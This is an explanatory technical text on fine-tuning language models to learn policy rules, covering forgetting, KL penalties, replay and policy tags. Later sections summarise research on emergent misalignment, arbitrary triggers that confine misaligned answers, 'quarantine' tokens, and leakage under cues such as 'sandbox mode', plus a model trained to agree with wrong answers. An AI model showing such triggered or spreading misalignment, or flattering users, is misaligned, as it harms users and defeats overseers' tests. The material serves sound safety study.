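Using the same learning rate for two models can reverse their ranking. As in the earlier example of a single weight, each training step multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the sharpness. The table shows how far two hypothetical models are from the best value after ten steps, starting from a distance of 1.

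| Learning rate | Flatter model (h = 1) | Sharper model (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.21 | 0.09 | 2.59 |

At a learning rate of 0.10, the sharper model learns faster. At 0.19, it learns more slowly because each step overshoots, and at 0.21 it gets worse. Someone who tested only 0.19 would conclude that the sharper model is harder to teach.

Real models can show the same pattern. When Joshi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, the settings with higher learning rates led to a smaller gain and a 33-point loss elsewhere. Qwen3 also learned less than Qwen2.5 and lost an old ability, and a learning rate that was too high for Qwen3 could have caused both.

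Qwen3's IFEval score is evidence against this explanation because it barely changed, whereas the higher settings in the tool-use experiment cut instruction following from 73 to 40. A rate that damaged Qwen3 broadly would probably have lowered its score too. A rate that was too low could explain why Qwen3 was still improving at 30,000 trajectories, but it would hardly explain why Qwen3 stopped following other policies after only 1,000. The lack of a policy in the training prompts remains a more likely cause of that loss.

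The off-policy explanation is also untested for these two models. Both were trained on the same gold reasoning, which may have been further from Qwen3's usual way of answering than from Qwen2.5's. Measuring the KL divergence between each model before and after training, on the policy tasks, would show which model changed more.

If off-policy data was the problem, self-distillation might help Qwen3 more than Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 could barely use a policy document in its prompt, so only Qwen3 could act as a useful teacher from the document alone. Adding worked examples to the teacher's prompt could narrow the gap. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about recent natural disasters, it answered 75% of questions fully correctly if its teacher's prompt contained only the article, and 89% if the prompt also included the answer. With self-distillation, a stronger model's ability to use its prompt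 would help it learn new rules.

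## Penalties and replay that hold a model near its starting point

Lower learning rates and on-policy data reduce forgetting indirectly, by keeping changes to the model small. Developers can also reduce it directly, by adding a prior-preservation penalty to the training loss or by using replay, which mixes earlier training text or similar text into the new data. Both methods can protect abilities unrelated to the new rule, but a penalty can also stop the model from learning the rule. How well a penalty works depends largely on the text developers use to measure it.

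### A penalty for changing the model's outputs

The usual penalty is a KL divergence. Training then minimises

L = L_new + β × average over x of D_KL(p_trained(· | x) ‖ p_original(· | x))

Here L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, x is a text on which the program compares the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0 this is plain SFT. The program must also run the original model on each text. Riemer and colleagues point out that with LoRA it can do so by switching the adapter off, which saves keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

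For a small change φ in the weights, the divergence is approximately

D_KL ≈ ½ φᵀFφ

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. A large entry means that moving the weight changes the outputs a lot, so the penalty holds that weight more tightly.

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues used this idea in 2017 in a method called elastic weight consolidation. They estimated the Fisher information F_i of each weight on the old task and added the following term to the loss, ignoring interactions between weights:

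(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

A KL penalty acts directly on changes in the model's outputs, so developers don't have to estimate F. The penalty also remains accurate when the weights move too far for the approximation to hold.

In an example with a single weight, w starts at 0 and the new task pulls it toward 1 with a curvature of 1. With β = 0.25 and F as the weight's importance to old skills, the total loss is ½(w − 1)² + ½ × 0.25 × F × w², which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + 0.25F).

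| Importance F | Final weight | New-task loss left (0.50 at the start) | Divergence from the original | Divergence without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 5.00 |

The penalty prevents most of the damage from moving the important weight, but about half of the new task remains unlearned. The outcome is better if the model has another way to learn the task. Suppose the task requires only that two weights, with importances of 1 and 10, add up to 1. They settle at 0.74 and 0.07. The model learns slightly more than it did with the unimportant weight alone, and it hardly moves the important one.

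### When the penalty covers the new rule

Developers often measure the penalty on the new task's own examples, because they already have them. For a rule that contradicts an old habit, this works against the training. Suppose every example gives the silver member's second bag free, and consider only the choice between "free" and "$50". With β = 0.25, the total loss is lowest at these probabilities:

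| Original probability of "free" | Probability of "free" after training |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.56 |

Without the penalty, the probability would approach 1 in every row. The same penalty weakens the new rule more when the model has a firmer habit of charging $50. If the developers measured the penalty only on other requests, such as flight changes, it would not directly discourage the model from offering the free bag.

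Many new tasks don't contradict a firm habit. Riemer and colleagues measured the penalty on the new examples when they trained Qwen2.5 models on writing tasks such as composing headlines. The table shows averages over four model sizes, in points.

| β | Gain on the new tasks | Loss on six general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

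The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning, while the strongest eliminated forgetting but also most of the gain. The penalty did not include the general tests, so keeping outputs steady on headlines must also have limited changes that would have harmed programming or general knowledge.

### What five defences cost in learning

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may start giving harmful advice about everyday life. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs a defence that stops this spread without blocking ordinary learning.

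Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of 5,400 bad examples, covering code, law, medicine and security. They then measured how often the model gave harmful answers to general questions and how often it showed the narrow behaviour it had been taught. They also trained it on two harmless tasks: algebra with swapped symbols, where "+" might stand for a different operation, and answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

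Their KL penalty had a strength of 0.1 and applied to the training examples themselves. A second penalty limited changes in the model's internal activations. The persona-vector method adds a pattern of activity linked to "evil" answers during training, so that training moves the weights less in that direction. Interleaving mixes in 5% of ordinary helpful answers, chosen at random or by a score. The score is higher for answers that misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does, and the researchers removed refusals from the selection. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt.

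All figures are percentages, and the first two columns are averages over the four bad datasets.

| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Narrow behaviour | Swapped symbols: correct | Faroese: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
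| Random helpful answers | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected helpful answers | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty stopped most of the spread, but it roughly halved the narrow behaviour and prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. When the symbols kept their usual meaning, the model did better with the penalty (48%) than without it (37%).

The untrained model also scored 0% in Faroese, but the penalty did no harm there, so a company cannot predict from a low starting score whether a penalty will block learning. The model has a firm expectation of what "+" means, but it probably had no firm wrong answers to the Faroese questions. An airline rule that contradicts common practice is more like the swapped symbols. The arbitrary numbers in Liu and colleagues' artificial policies may be more like Faroese, so a penalty might interfere less with learning them.

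These scores come from single runs, and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn the swapped symbols. Kaczér and colleagues repeated a smaller test three times, using reinforcement learning to teach maths to Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, to 88% with a KL penalty and to 91% with 5% helpful answers mixed in. With a persona vector, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Mixing in selected examples had the smallest drawbacks overall, although the model gave incoherent answers to 13% of general questions, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty.

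### Good changes disappear too

A KL penalty discourages harmful and useful departures from the original model alike. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, which covers 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and instruction following. They trained two models with 3 billion weights on maths and programming at several penalty strengths, and compared 112 scores with those of the original models.

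| β | Average shift in points | Scores classed as shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average shift, moving scores back towards their starting values whether SFT had made them worse or better. Elcock and colleagues do not report how well the penalised models learned maths or programming, so the penalty's effect on that learning is unknown. In some of the other experiments, a penalty strength of 0.1 had already greatly reduced learning.

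Stopping training early would not have been a good substitute, because in one model trained on maths the instruction-following score had already dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested, compared with 11.8 at the end. Reinforcement learning with a KL weight of only 0.005 caused much smaller shifts than SFT, averaging 1.5 points against 5.0 across four models. The reinforcement learning runs also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of on-policy data.

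*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes narrowing the penalty to allow useful changes, by comparing the two models only on their correct responses. For the baggage request, training could then remove "$50" without penalty while preserving the original balance between "That bag is free" and "No baggage charge applies". The paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty keeps a model below the best achievable accuracy whenever the original is imperfect, and that the narrower penalty avoids this. It also reports a better trade-off between new learning and old abilities at several model sizes. To use this method, a company would need a way to tell which responses are correct.

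### How much old text is enough?

Replay leaves the new examples free of any penalty and protects the model through other text. In its simplest form, developers mix some of the original pretraining text into the new data. Bethune and colleagues did this in 1,500 fine-tuning runs, with five model sizes, twelve subject areas, five amounts of new text and five shares of old text from 0% to 5%. With a share p of old text, their formula for forgetting becomes

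rise in old loss = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where β is an exponent, not the penalty strength. Adding old text has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the number of weights N by 1 + Bp. For scientific papers, B is 544, so a share of 1% counts like a model 6.4 times as large. For a set of mathematics problems, which differ more from ordinary web text, B is 9,135 and the factor is 92. The next table applies the formula to the smallest model after training on 30 million tokens of scientific papers.

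| Share of old text | Rise in old loss per token |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 |
| 0.5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.11 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% old text is enough to prevent forgetting. In this example, that share removes about two-thirds of the forgetting, and the constant E of 0.06 would remain with any share. The old text hardly affected how well the models learned the new subject, and it sometimes helped when new text was scarce. But these runs measured only the loss on pretraining text. A model could predict web pages as well as before and still stop following a document in its prompt.

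Most companies also have no access to the pretraining text of the model they use. Riemer and colleagues instead used passages from a public web collection and trained the model to predict them. Adding one passage per new example doubled the computation of plain fine-tuning, but it reduced the average drop on general tests from 15.4 points to 5.4 without harming performance on the new tasks. Seven passages per example took eight times the computation of plain fine-tuning and still left a drop of 4.9 points. Combining one passage per example with the weakest KL penalty was a better use of resources, with a drop of 2.8 points on general tests and a gain of 2.6 points on the new tasks.

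### Replay text from the model itself

A language model can also write its own replay text. Marek and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They gave the original model only the start-of-text marker, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a report on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

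They then penalised changes in the model's predictions on this text while training it on Verilog. Forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge almost disappeared. The penalty worked equally well on public pretraining text from another model, OLMo 3. But when they trained Llama to predict the OLMo text instead, it forgot more than with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forced the model to learn another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only held its predictions steady.

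This differs from the result of Riemer and colleagues, whose models benefited from predicting public web text. Those models were prone to far more forgetting, which may be why even an imperfect substitute for the original data helped. A KL penalty on the replay text looks safer because it doesn't require text that closely matches the original data.

For self-generated text, the two losses are closely related. If x is text sampled from the original model, then

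average of [−ln p_trained(x)] = D_KL(p_original ‖ p_trained) + a constant

Learning to predict the original model's own text therefore has the same average effect as a KL penalty with the two models in the opposite order from the earlier formula. The KL penalty is less noisy. If the original model gives "silver" a probability of 0.7 and "gold" 0.3, a single sampled text contains only one of these words, and training pushes the model fully towards that word. The KL penalty uses both probabilities at every step.

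Liu and colleagues may have taken the term "prior preservation" from *DreamBooth* (2022), which teaches an image generator to link a unique identifier to one subject, such as a particular dog. Its "class-specific prior-preservation loss" uses pictures of ordinary dogs generated by a frozen copy of the original model, as *The Big Data Myth* (2023) explains. The method is therefore a form of self-generated replay.

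Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but they could not generate text varied enough to make much difference. Marek and colleagues may have succeeded because they sampled without a topic or instruction, because they used a KL penalty, or because of the model they chose.

In a small experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. It lost the earlier tasks completely without replay, but kept them all when training included examples it had generated before each new task. Two of the tasks can require different answers for the same numbers, and a word at the start of the prompt identifies the task. Replay thus preserved an old rule alongside a conflicting new one when the prompt identified which to apply.

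### Limits on space and speed

Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained it on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at what it already knew. A similar model with much shorter pretraining learned Spanish and forgot little. In further tests, strong penalties stopped small or long-pretrained models from reaching the target Spanish loss even after 100 passes through the data. This limit is unlikely to matter when training Qwen3-32B on a policy document, which would take up a tiny fraction of the model's estimated capacity.

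A strong penalty on replay text need not prevent learning if the model has enough capacity. Marek and colleagues used a penalty strength (β) of 10 when they trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, and the model still learned while forgetting very little. Kaczér and colleagues used a penalty a hundred times weaker, and it prevented their model from learning the swapped symbols. The models and training differ too much to compare these strengths directly, but a value of β means little unless developers also state which text they used to measure the penalty.

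Replay can also save time. Halving the learning rate to limit forgetting roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new task. In tests with English and Spanish, replay let the models learn quickly at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such rates usually cause.

### Jupiter-N, a reasoning model trained with replay

Researchers have also applied these methods to much larger models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes the further training of Nemotron 3 Super, a reasoning model from Nvidia with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for each token. The aim was to improve its use of a computer terminal, teach it Welsh and make it more familiar with British culture.

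Replay made up about 22% of the roughly 116,000 training examples, but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples were so long. It had three parts:

- 8,200 answers to general requests, written by the original model with and without reasoning
- about 2,100 longer examples of the original model's reasoning
- 15,000 examples from its original instruction training, which Nvidia had published.

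| Test | Original model | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh general knowledge, no reasoning | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| School maths | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| IFEval, with reasoning | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| IFEval, no reasoning | 79.9 | 81.0 |

The model learned new skills and kept its old scores, which is evidence against the idea that a strong reasoning model must lose abilities when developers train it further. The gain on terminal tasks is uncertain because it amounts to five of 55 tasks.

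The results also can't show that replay protected the model, because Drayson did not train a 120-billion-weight version without it. The training used LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, which may have been enough to protect the model without replay. Drayson did compare versions of a 4-billion-weight model.

| 4-billion-weight model, with reasoning | IFEval | School maths |
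|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Trained without synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Trained with synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay seems to have restored most of the lost instruction following but none of the lost maths ability. Other settings also changed between these runs, so this comparison is only suggestive. In a separate series of runs without reasoning, adding Welsh conversations to a mixture that already contained replay left the IFEval score at 76.9, compared with 83.7 for the original model. Drayson responded by adding more instruction-following data to the final mixture.

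### Replay for a policy document

No published study appears to have tested a KL penalty or replay when training a strong reasoning model to internalise a policy document. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, the losses for Qwen3 contain no penalty for departing from the original model, and the training data comes from the policy document. Jupiter-N is a strong reasoning model trained with replay, but it learned a language and practical skills rather than a policy document.

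General replay text might not have prevented Qwen3's most serious failure. The model kept its IFEval score but stopped following a different policy in its prompt. Web pages and everyday conversations rarely require a model to apply a long set of rules, so a penalty measured on them might barely reflect this loss. Liu and colleagues expect that improving results on replaced or changed policies will require additional training data.

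Their policy generator could supply the replay data. Developers could run the original Qwen3 on tasks under many other policies, with each policy's document in the prompt, and use the resulting conversations as replay. They would have to keep only the successful ones, because the original model completed just 53% of tasks at the difficulty level of the substitution test, and a penalty for moving away from its failed conversations would preserve its mistakes.

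An experiment could then train three versions of Qwen3 on the same policy, measuring the KL penalty on different data for each: the policy's own examples, general text from the model, or conversations under other policies. The researchers would adjust β until all three versions were equally good at the trained policy, then run the substitution test. If only the third version could still follow a new document, the choice of replay data would matter more than simply having a penalty.

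## Tying a rule to an identifier

A policy identifier might teach a model where a new rule applies. Replay and KL penalties don't do this, though they can preserve what the model already does. Liu and colleagues introduced identifiers mainly to help the model recall the right rules from its weights. Ideally, a rule would also govern the model's behaviour only when its identifier is present, but training on examples with the identifier does not by itself guarantee this selective internalisation.

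### Why tagged examples are not enough

Suppose an airline trains a model on the rule that a silver member's second bag is free, and includes its tag in every training prompt. The model could learn either "if the tag is present, the bag is free" or "the bag is free", because both rules fit the examples equally well.

A small made-up model shows what training does with this choice. Let the score for "free" over "$50" be

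s = −3 + a + b·t

where t is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. Training adjusts a and b, which both start at zero. The probability of "free" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), or about 5% at the start. In tagged examples t is always 1, so every training step moves a and b by the same amount.

| Training data | a | b | "Free" with the tag | "Free" without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
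| Tagged examples only | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Tagged examples, plus untagged ones that keep the original answer | 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% |

Besides the tag, a real prompt has many features that stay the same throughout training, such as the general instruction, the format and the subject. If the tag and nine other features shared the change equally, removing only the tag would lower the probability of "free" from 95% to 92%. The rule would rarely show up in unrelated prompts, which have few of these features, so a general test such as IFEval could completely miss its leakage into similar prompts without the tag.

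### A contrasting data set

The airline can avoid the problem by varying the tag while keeping the customer's request the same. In each of these examples, a silver member in economy asks about a second bag.

| What the prompt contains | Training answer | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-1356X | Free | This tag calls up the rule |
| No tag and no document | The original model's answer, such as a question about which airline it is | The rule is not a general default |
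| The tag of a second airline, which allows one free bag | $50 | Each tag has its own rules |
| The full document of a third airline, which also allows one free bag | $50 | A document in the prompt overrides trained rules |

The answers have to vary too, because if every document in the training prompts led to a $50 charge, the model could learn to charge $50 whenever it saw a document, without reading it. Some of the other policies should allow two bags or set a different fee. The original model can write the answers for untagged prompts and for prompts with a document, as long as the airline discards any wrong answers. These examples would also serve as replay.

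Selective internalisation has to pass three tests:

- **Application:** the model follows the rule when its tag is present.
- **Silence:** the rule has no effect when the tag is absent.
- **Yielding:** the model follows a different policy when the prompt supplies one.

The silence test needs a comparison with the original model, which may sometimes make the bag free anyway. In the calculation above, training on tagged examples raised the untagged rate from 5% to 50%, a leakage of 45 percentage points. Leakage is easier to recognise with artificial policies, because a model given neither the tag nor the document is unlikely to enter the right numbers by chance.

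### Four policies in one model

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on four policies at once, with three, five, eight and twelve tasks. The table compares this with training a separate model on each policy, using continued pretraining and SFT with 30,000 gold trajectories.

| Tasks in the policy | Trained alone | Trained with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 76% | 78% |
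| 12 | 70% | 72% |

Across the five training sizes, the two scores in each pair never differed by more than two points, and in 13 of the 20 pairs they were identical. Separate training runs usually differ by more than that, so the experiment is worth repeating. All four policies had simple rules (workflow level 1). Liu and colleagues note that training on many more policies would take a lot of computation.

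The result also bears on whether Qwen3 can keep the policies separate. In the sample policy, tasks have names such as "Task-Type-1". If all four policies use these names, the same request has a different correct answer under each policy, and a model that ignored the tags would often apply the wrong rules. The high scores then suggest that Qwen3 used the tags, unless something else in the queries identified the policy. Marek and colleagues' tiny model likewise kept two conflicting rules for the same numbers separate when a word in the prompt identified the task.

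Liu and colleagues did not run the silence test. Models trained on a single policy almost always failed the yielding test. There are no yielding results for the four-policy model. The prompts in that test contained a new document but no tag, so the failures could come from leakage, a lost ability to use documents, or both. Testing an untagged prompt without any document would help distinguish these causes.

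### When the trained text returns to the prompt

A company may also put the original policy back in the prompt, for instance because an older application still includes it. *When Context Returns*, from June 2026, tests this in 14 combinations of models and tasks. The researchers used on-policy distillation to train student models to behave as if they had a system prompt, hints for a game or general advice on maths problems, then put that text back in the prompt. In eight of the 14, accuracy fell and the model got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text.

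The table gives the percentage of medical questions answered correctly. "Anchoring" is the researchers' remedy.

| Model | Original, with text | Trained, no text | Trained, with text | Trained with anchoring, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

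After training, the smaller Llama model had learned the text's lessons well enough to do without the text, but it did worse when given the text than it had before training. Across the medical questions and a second set on harmful content, six of eight trained models did worse with the text than their original versions. Ordinary distillation controls only what the model does without the text, so its behaviour with the text can drift.

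Anchoring adds a term to the loss for each request x and restored text c:

β × D_KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c))

Anchoring trains the model by moving its probabilities with the text towards its probabilities without the text, which stay fixed. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of correct answers that the text overturned. The average reduction over all 14 was 7.2 points. Anchoring did harm when the text was still useful. With hints, a small Qwen3 model won 86.5% of games on a frozen-lake puzzle before anchoring and 70.1% after.

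Anchoring could cause problems for a policy agent because it teaches the model that the text makes no difference, which is true only while the policy stays the same. An airline that used anchoring would also need examples with new documents, like the last row of the contrasting set.

Among students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights tested under the same teacher, the larger ones lost more correct answers on the harmful-content questions when the text returned. This is one of the few results in which interference grew with model size, but it comes from one task and one training run per size. The larger students also wrote longer answers, so differences had more room to build up. The study's largest fall in accuracy, 18 points on a box-pushing game, was far smaller than Qwen3-32B's loss with a replacement policy.

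### Inoculation prompting

The best evidence on whether training under a prompt confines a behaviour to that prompt comes from research on unwanted traits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with an unwanted trait, under a system prompt that asked for it. They then tested the models without the prompt, much as the silence test would.

In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, the model picked up both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples included the Spanish prompt, the model reliably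 answered in French without that prompt.

The loss formula suggests why this works. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the prompt lowers that token's loss from 6.9 to 0.11, leaving little for training to change. A new tag such as Policy-1356X has no meaning for the model, so it doesn't make the training answers more likely and gives no such protection.

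Tan and colleagues first trained a model on code with hidden security holes and put an arbitrary trigger string on every example. The model still developed emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. They then trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with the trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. The experiments differed in other ways, such as the trigger's position, but the results match the calculation above: an arbitrary trigger confines a behaviour when the data also includes examples of what to do without it.

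A model can also learn what a tag means before it is trained on the rule. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" confined the Spanish about as well as a direct description did, but "You are Alice" confined the capitals less well.

### A leaky quarantine

Confinement is often weaker than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on helpful and harmless answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models treated in any of these ways could pass standard tests but still be as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when the prompt contained certain cues. Mixing in helpful answers was also the defence with the fewest drawbacks in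 Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, so the low rates of harmful answers they reported may not hold under other prompts.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a cleaner boundary with a new token that had no earlier associations. They trained a pretrained Nvidia model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context, marked by the new token, and mixed in an equal amount of old pretraining text. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice about money, health and extreme sports, with the token in the system prompt.

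Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained under the same prompt without first learning what "quarantine" meant. The tag's effect therefore depended on the model having learned its meaning. However, ordinary words could still trigger the risky advice when the token was absent.

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Misaligned answers on other tests |
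|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the token. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, each of the four led to misaligned answers at most 2% of the time, so their wording alone did not cause the misalignment.

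The method was also hard to tune. It worked worse with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. It was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. Ordinary inoculation prompting led to less risky advice and about the same amount of broader misalignment.

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, some training sets contained risky advice written in German or Shakespearean English, and the model kept using these styles without the token. The documents had linked only unsafe behaviour to the quarantine, so other habits learned there spread. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a success, but it would be a failure for an airline. A baggage rule learned under a tag might spread in the same way unless the training data shows that the rule belongs to the tag.

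### Which prompts let a rule out

Leakage seems to depend on how the model represents a prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to answer, compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples, and counted how often each test prompt brought the trait back. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the system prompt used in training.

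In the smaller model, the return of emergent misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.89 with similarity and 0.67 with a measure based on the text of the prompts. For writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24, so similar wording did not predict the trait's return. These are correlations in one model family, and Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the behaviour would change too.

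An airline could use the same measurement to choose prompts for the silence test, starting with the untagged prompts whose activations most resemble those of tagged ones. These are likely to come from its own booking application, where the instructions and format match the training data. The finding also fits Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgetting, in which new facts mainly disturb old ones that the model represents similarly.

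### Adding the missing contrast

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of a contrasting data set. In its six experiments, each training set taught a wanted trait, such as adding historical background, alongside an unwanted one, such as dangerous sports advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, showing the wanted trait alone. Standard inoculation puts the inoculation prompt on every example. The stratified version keeps it on the mixed examples and gives the clean ones various other prompts, such as neutral instructions, unrelated text and explicit denials of the trait. It also repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of training.

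Stratified inoculation leaked less than the standard method in all six experiments and, on average, preserved more of the wanted trait. It also leaked less on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. A control that repeated the same examples equally often, but always under the inoculation prompt, did worse on average, so the pairing of prompts and answers had an effect beyond that of the extra clean data.

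Several details carry over to policy tags:

- **Varied prompts:** a single neutral prompt on the clean examples reduced average leakage, but a variety reduced it further. In the experiment on poetic style, the single prompt made leakage worse than standard inoculation.
- **Clean labels:** leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put mixed answers under the ordinary prompts. The opposite mistake had little effect. For an airline, a tagged rule that slips into the untagged examples would be the costlier error.
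- **Wrong tags:** in a further version, the trait appeared in training only with a designated password, and some clean examples had incorrect passwords. Even the most effective wrong or altered password then brought out much less of the trait than the correct one. Examples with another airline's tag would play the same part.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English prompt with a token that users cannot type. They first trained only that token's embedding, using matched pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then used the token as the label in stratified training and removed it from the finished model.

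With the same clean data, leakage was about the same without a label (0.129) as with an English label (0.126), on a danger scale from 0 to 1 averaged over sports and financial advice in three models. The trained token did better than the English label when a user typed the English request for the trait, which brought back misaligned answers 1.8% of the time with the token and 17.9% with the label. Putting the token back into the model restored the trait, so the training had hidden it without deleting it.

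An airline wants its rules to be hidden in this sense, available only through the tag. In Liu and colleagues' example prompts, the tags are ordinary text, so a customer could type one to call up another policy, perhaps one with better allowances. A token that only the airline's software can insert would prevent this. But the token's own training mattered. When Africa and Holmes used a new token that was just a copy of the one for "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in two of the three models.

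The method failed on two other traits. In a maths task that taught models to agree with wrong answers, a Qwen model did so in 27% of unlabelled cases, compared with 18% under stratified inoculation and 30% with no protection. In a task with abusive replies, typing the English request produced more abuse after this method than after stratified inoculation. The trained token also made one model, OLMo, lose part of the wanted trait. Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to predict which trained token would work well.

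### Business rules are not unwanted traits

These studies measure leakage carefully, but they study emergent misalignment, a broad change of character that can show up in almost any answer. A baggage rule differs in ways that could help or hurt. It can do little damage in a conversation about cooking, so its leakage should mostly affect travel questions.

However, developers train chat models to avoid harmful answers, which gives the models a strong default to return to without the prompt. Models have no such default for many business rules. The common practice of charging for a second bag could act as one, but it would also make the rule harder to learn.

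The aims also differ. A developer using inoculation never needs the unwanted trait, so a weaker trait under its prompt does no harm, but an airline needs the rule to work nearly every time the tag is present. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could weaken a trait under its own prompt by adding clean answers there, but doing the same to a policy agent would make it unreliable. Research on inoculation therefore provides much more evidence about silence than about application, and it hardly covers yielding, because the test prompts seldom contain a competing set of rules.

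Whether a behavior stays confined does not seem to depend on whether it is harmful. Writing in Spanish or in capital letters is harmless, yet both behaviors stayed confined when prompts named them. German also appeared without the token because nothing had linked the two.

### A separate adapter for each policy

An airline could also keep its rules separate by training a LoRA adapter for each policy on the same frozen model. The routing system would then load an adapter instead of inserting a tag. Without an adapter, the model is identical to the original, so the rule cannot affect its answers.

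| Situation | Identifier in one shared model | One adapter per policy |
|---|---|---|
| No policy applies | The rule may leak | The original model answers |
| The prompt contains a new policy | The model must have learned to yield | The original model answers |
| The prompt changes part of a trained policy | The model must combine trained and new rules | The same problem remains |
| One request involves two policies | The prompt can contain both tags | The adapters would have to work together |
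| One policy changes | Retraining may disturb the others | Only one adapter needs retraining |
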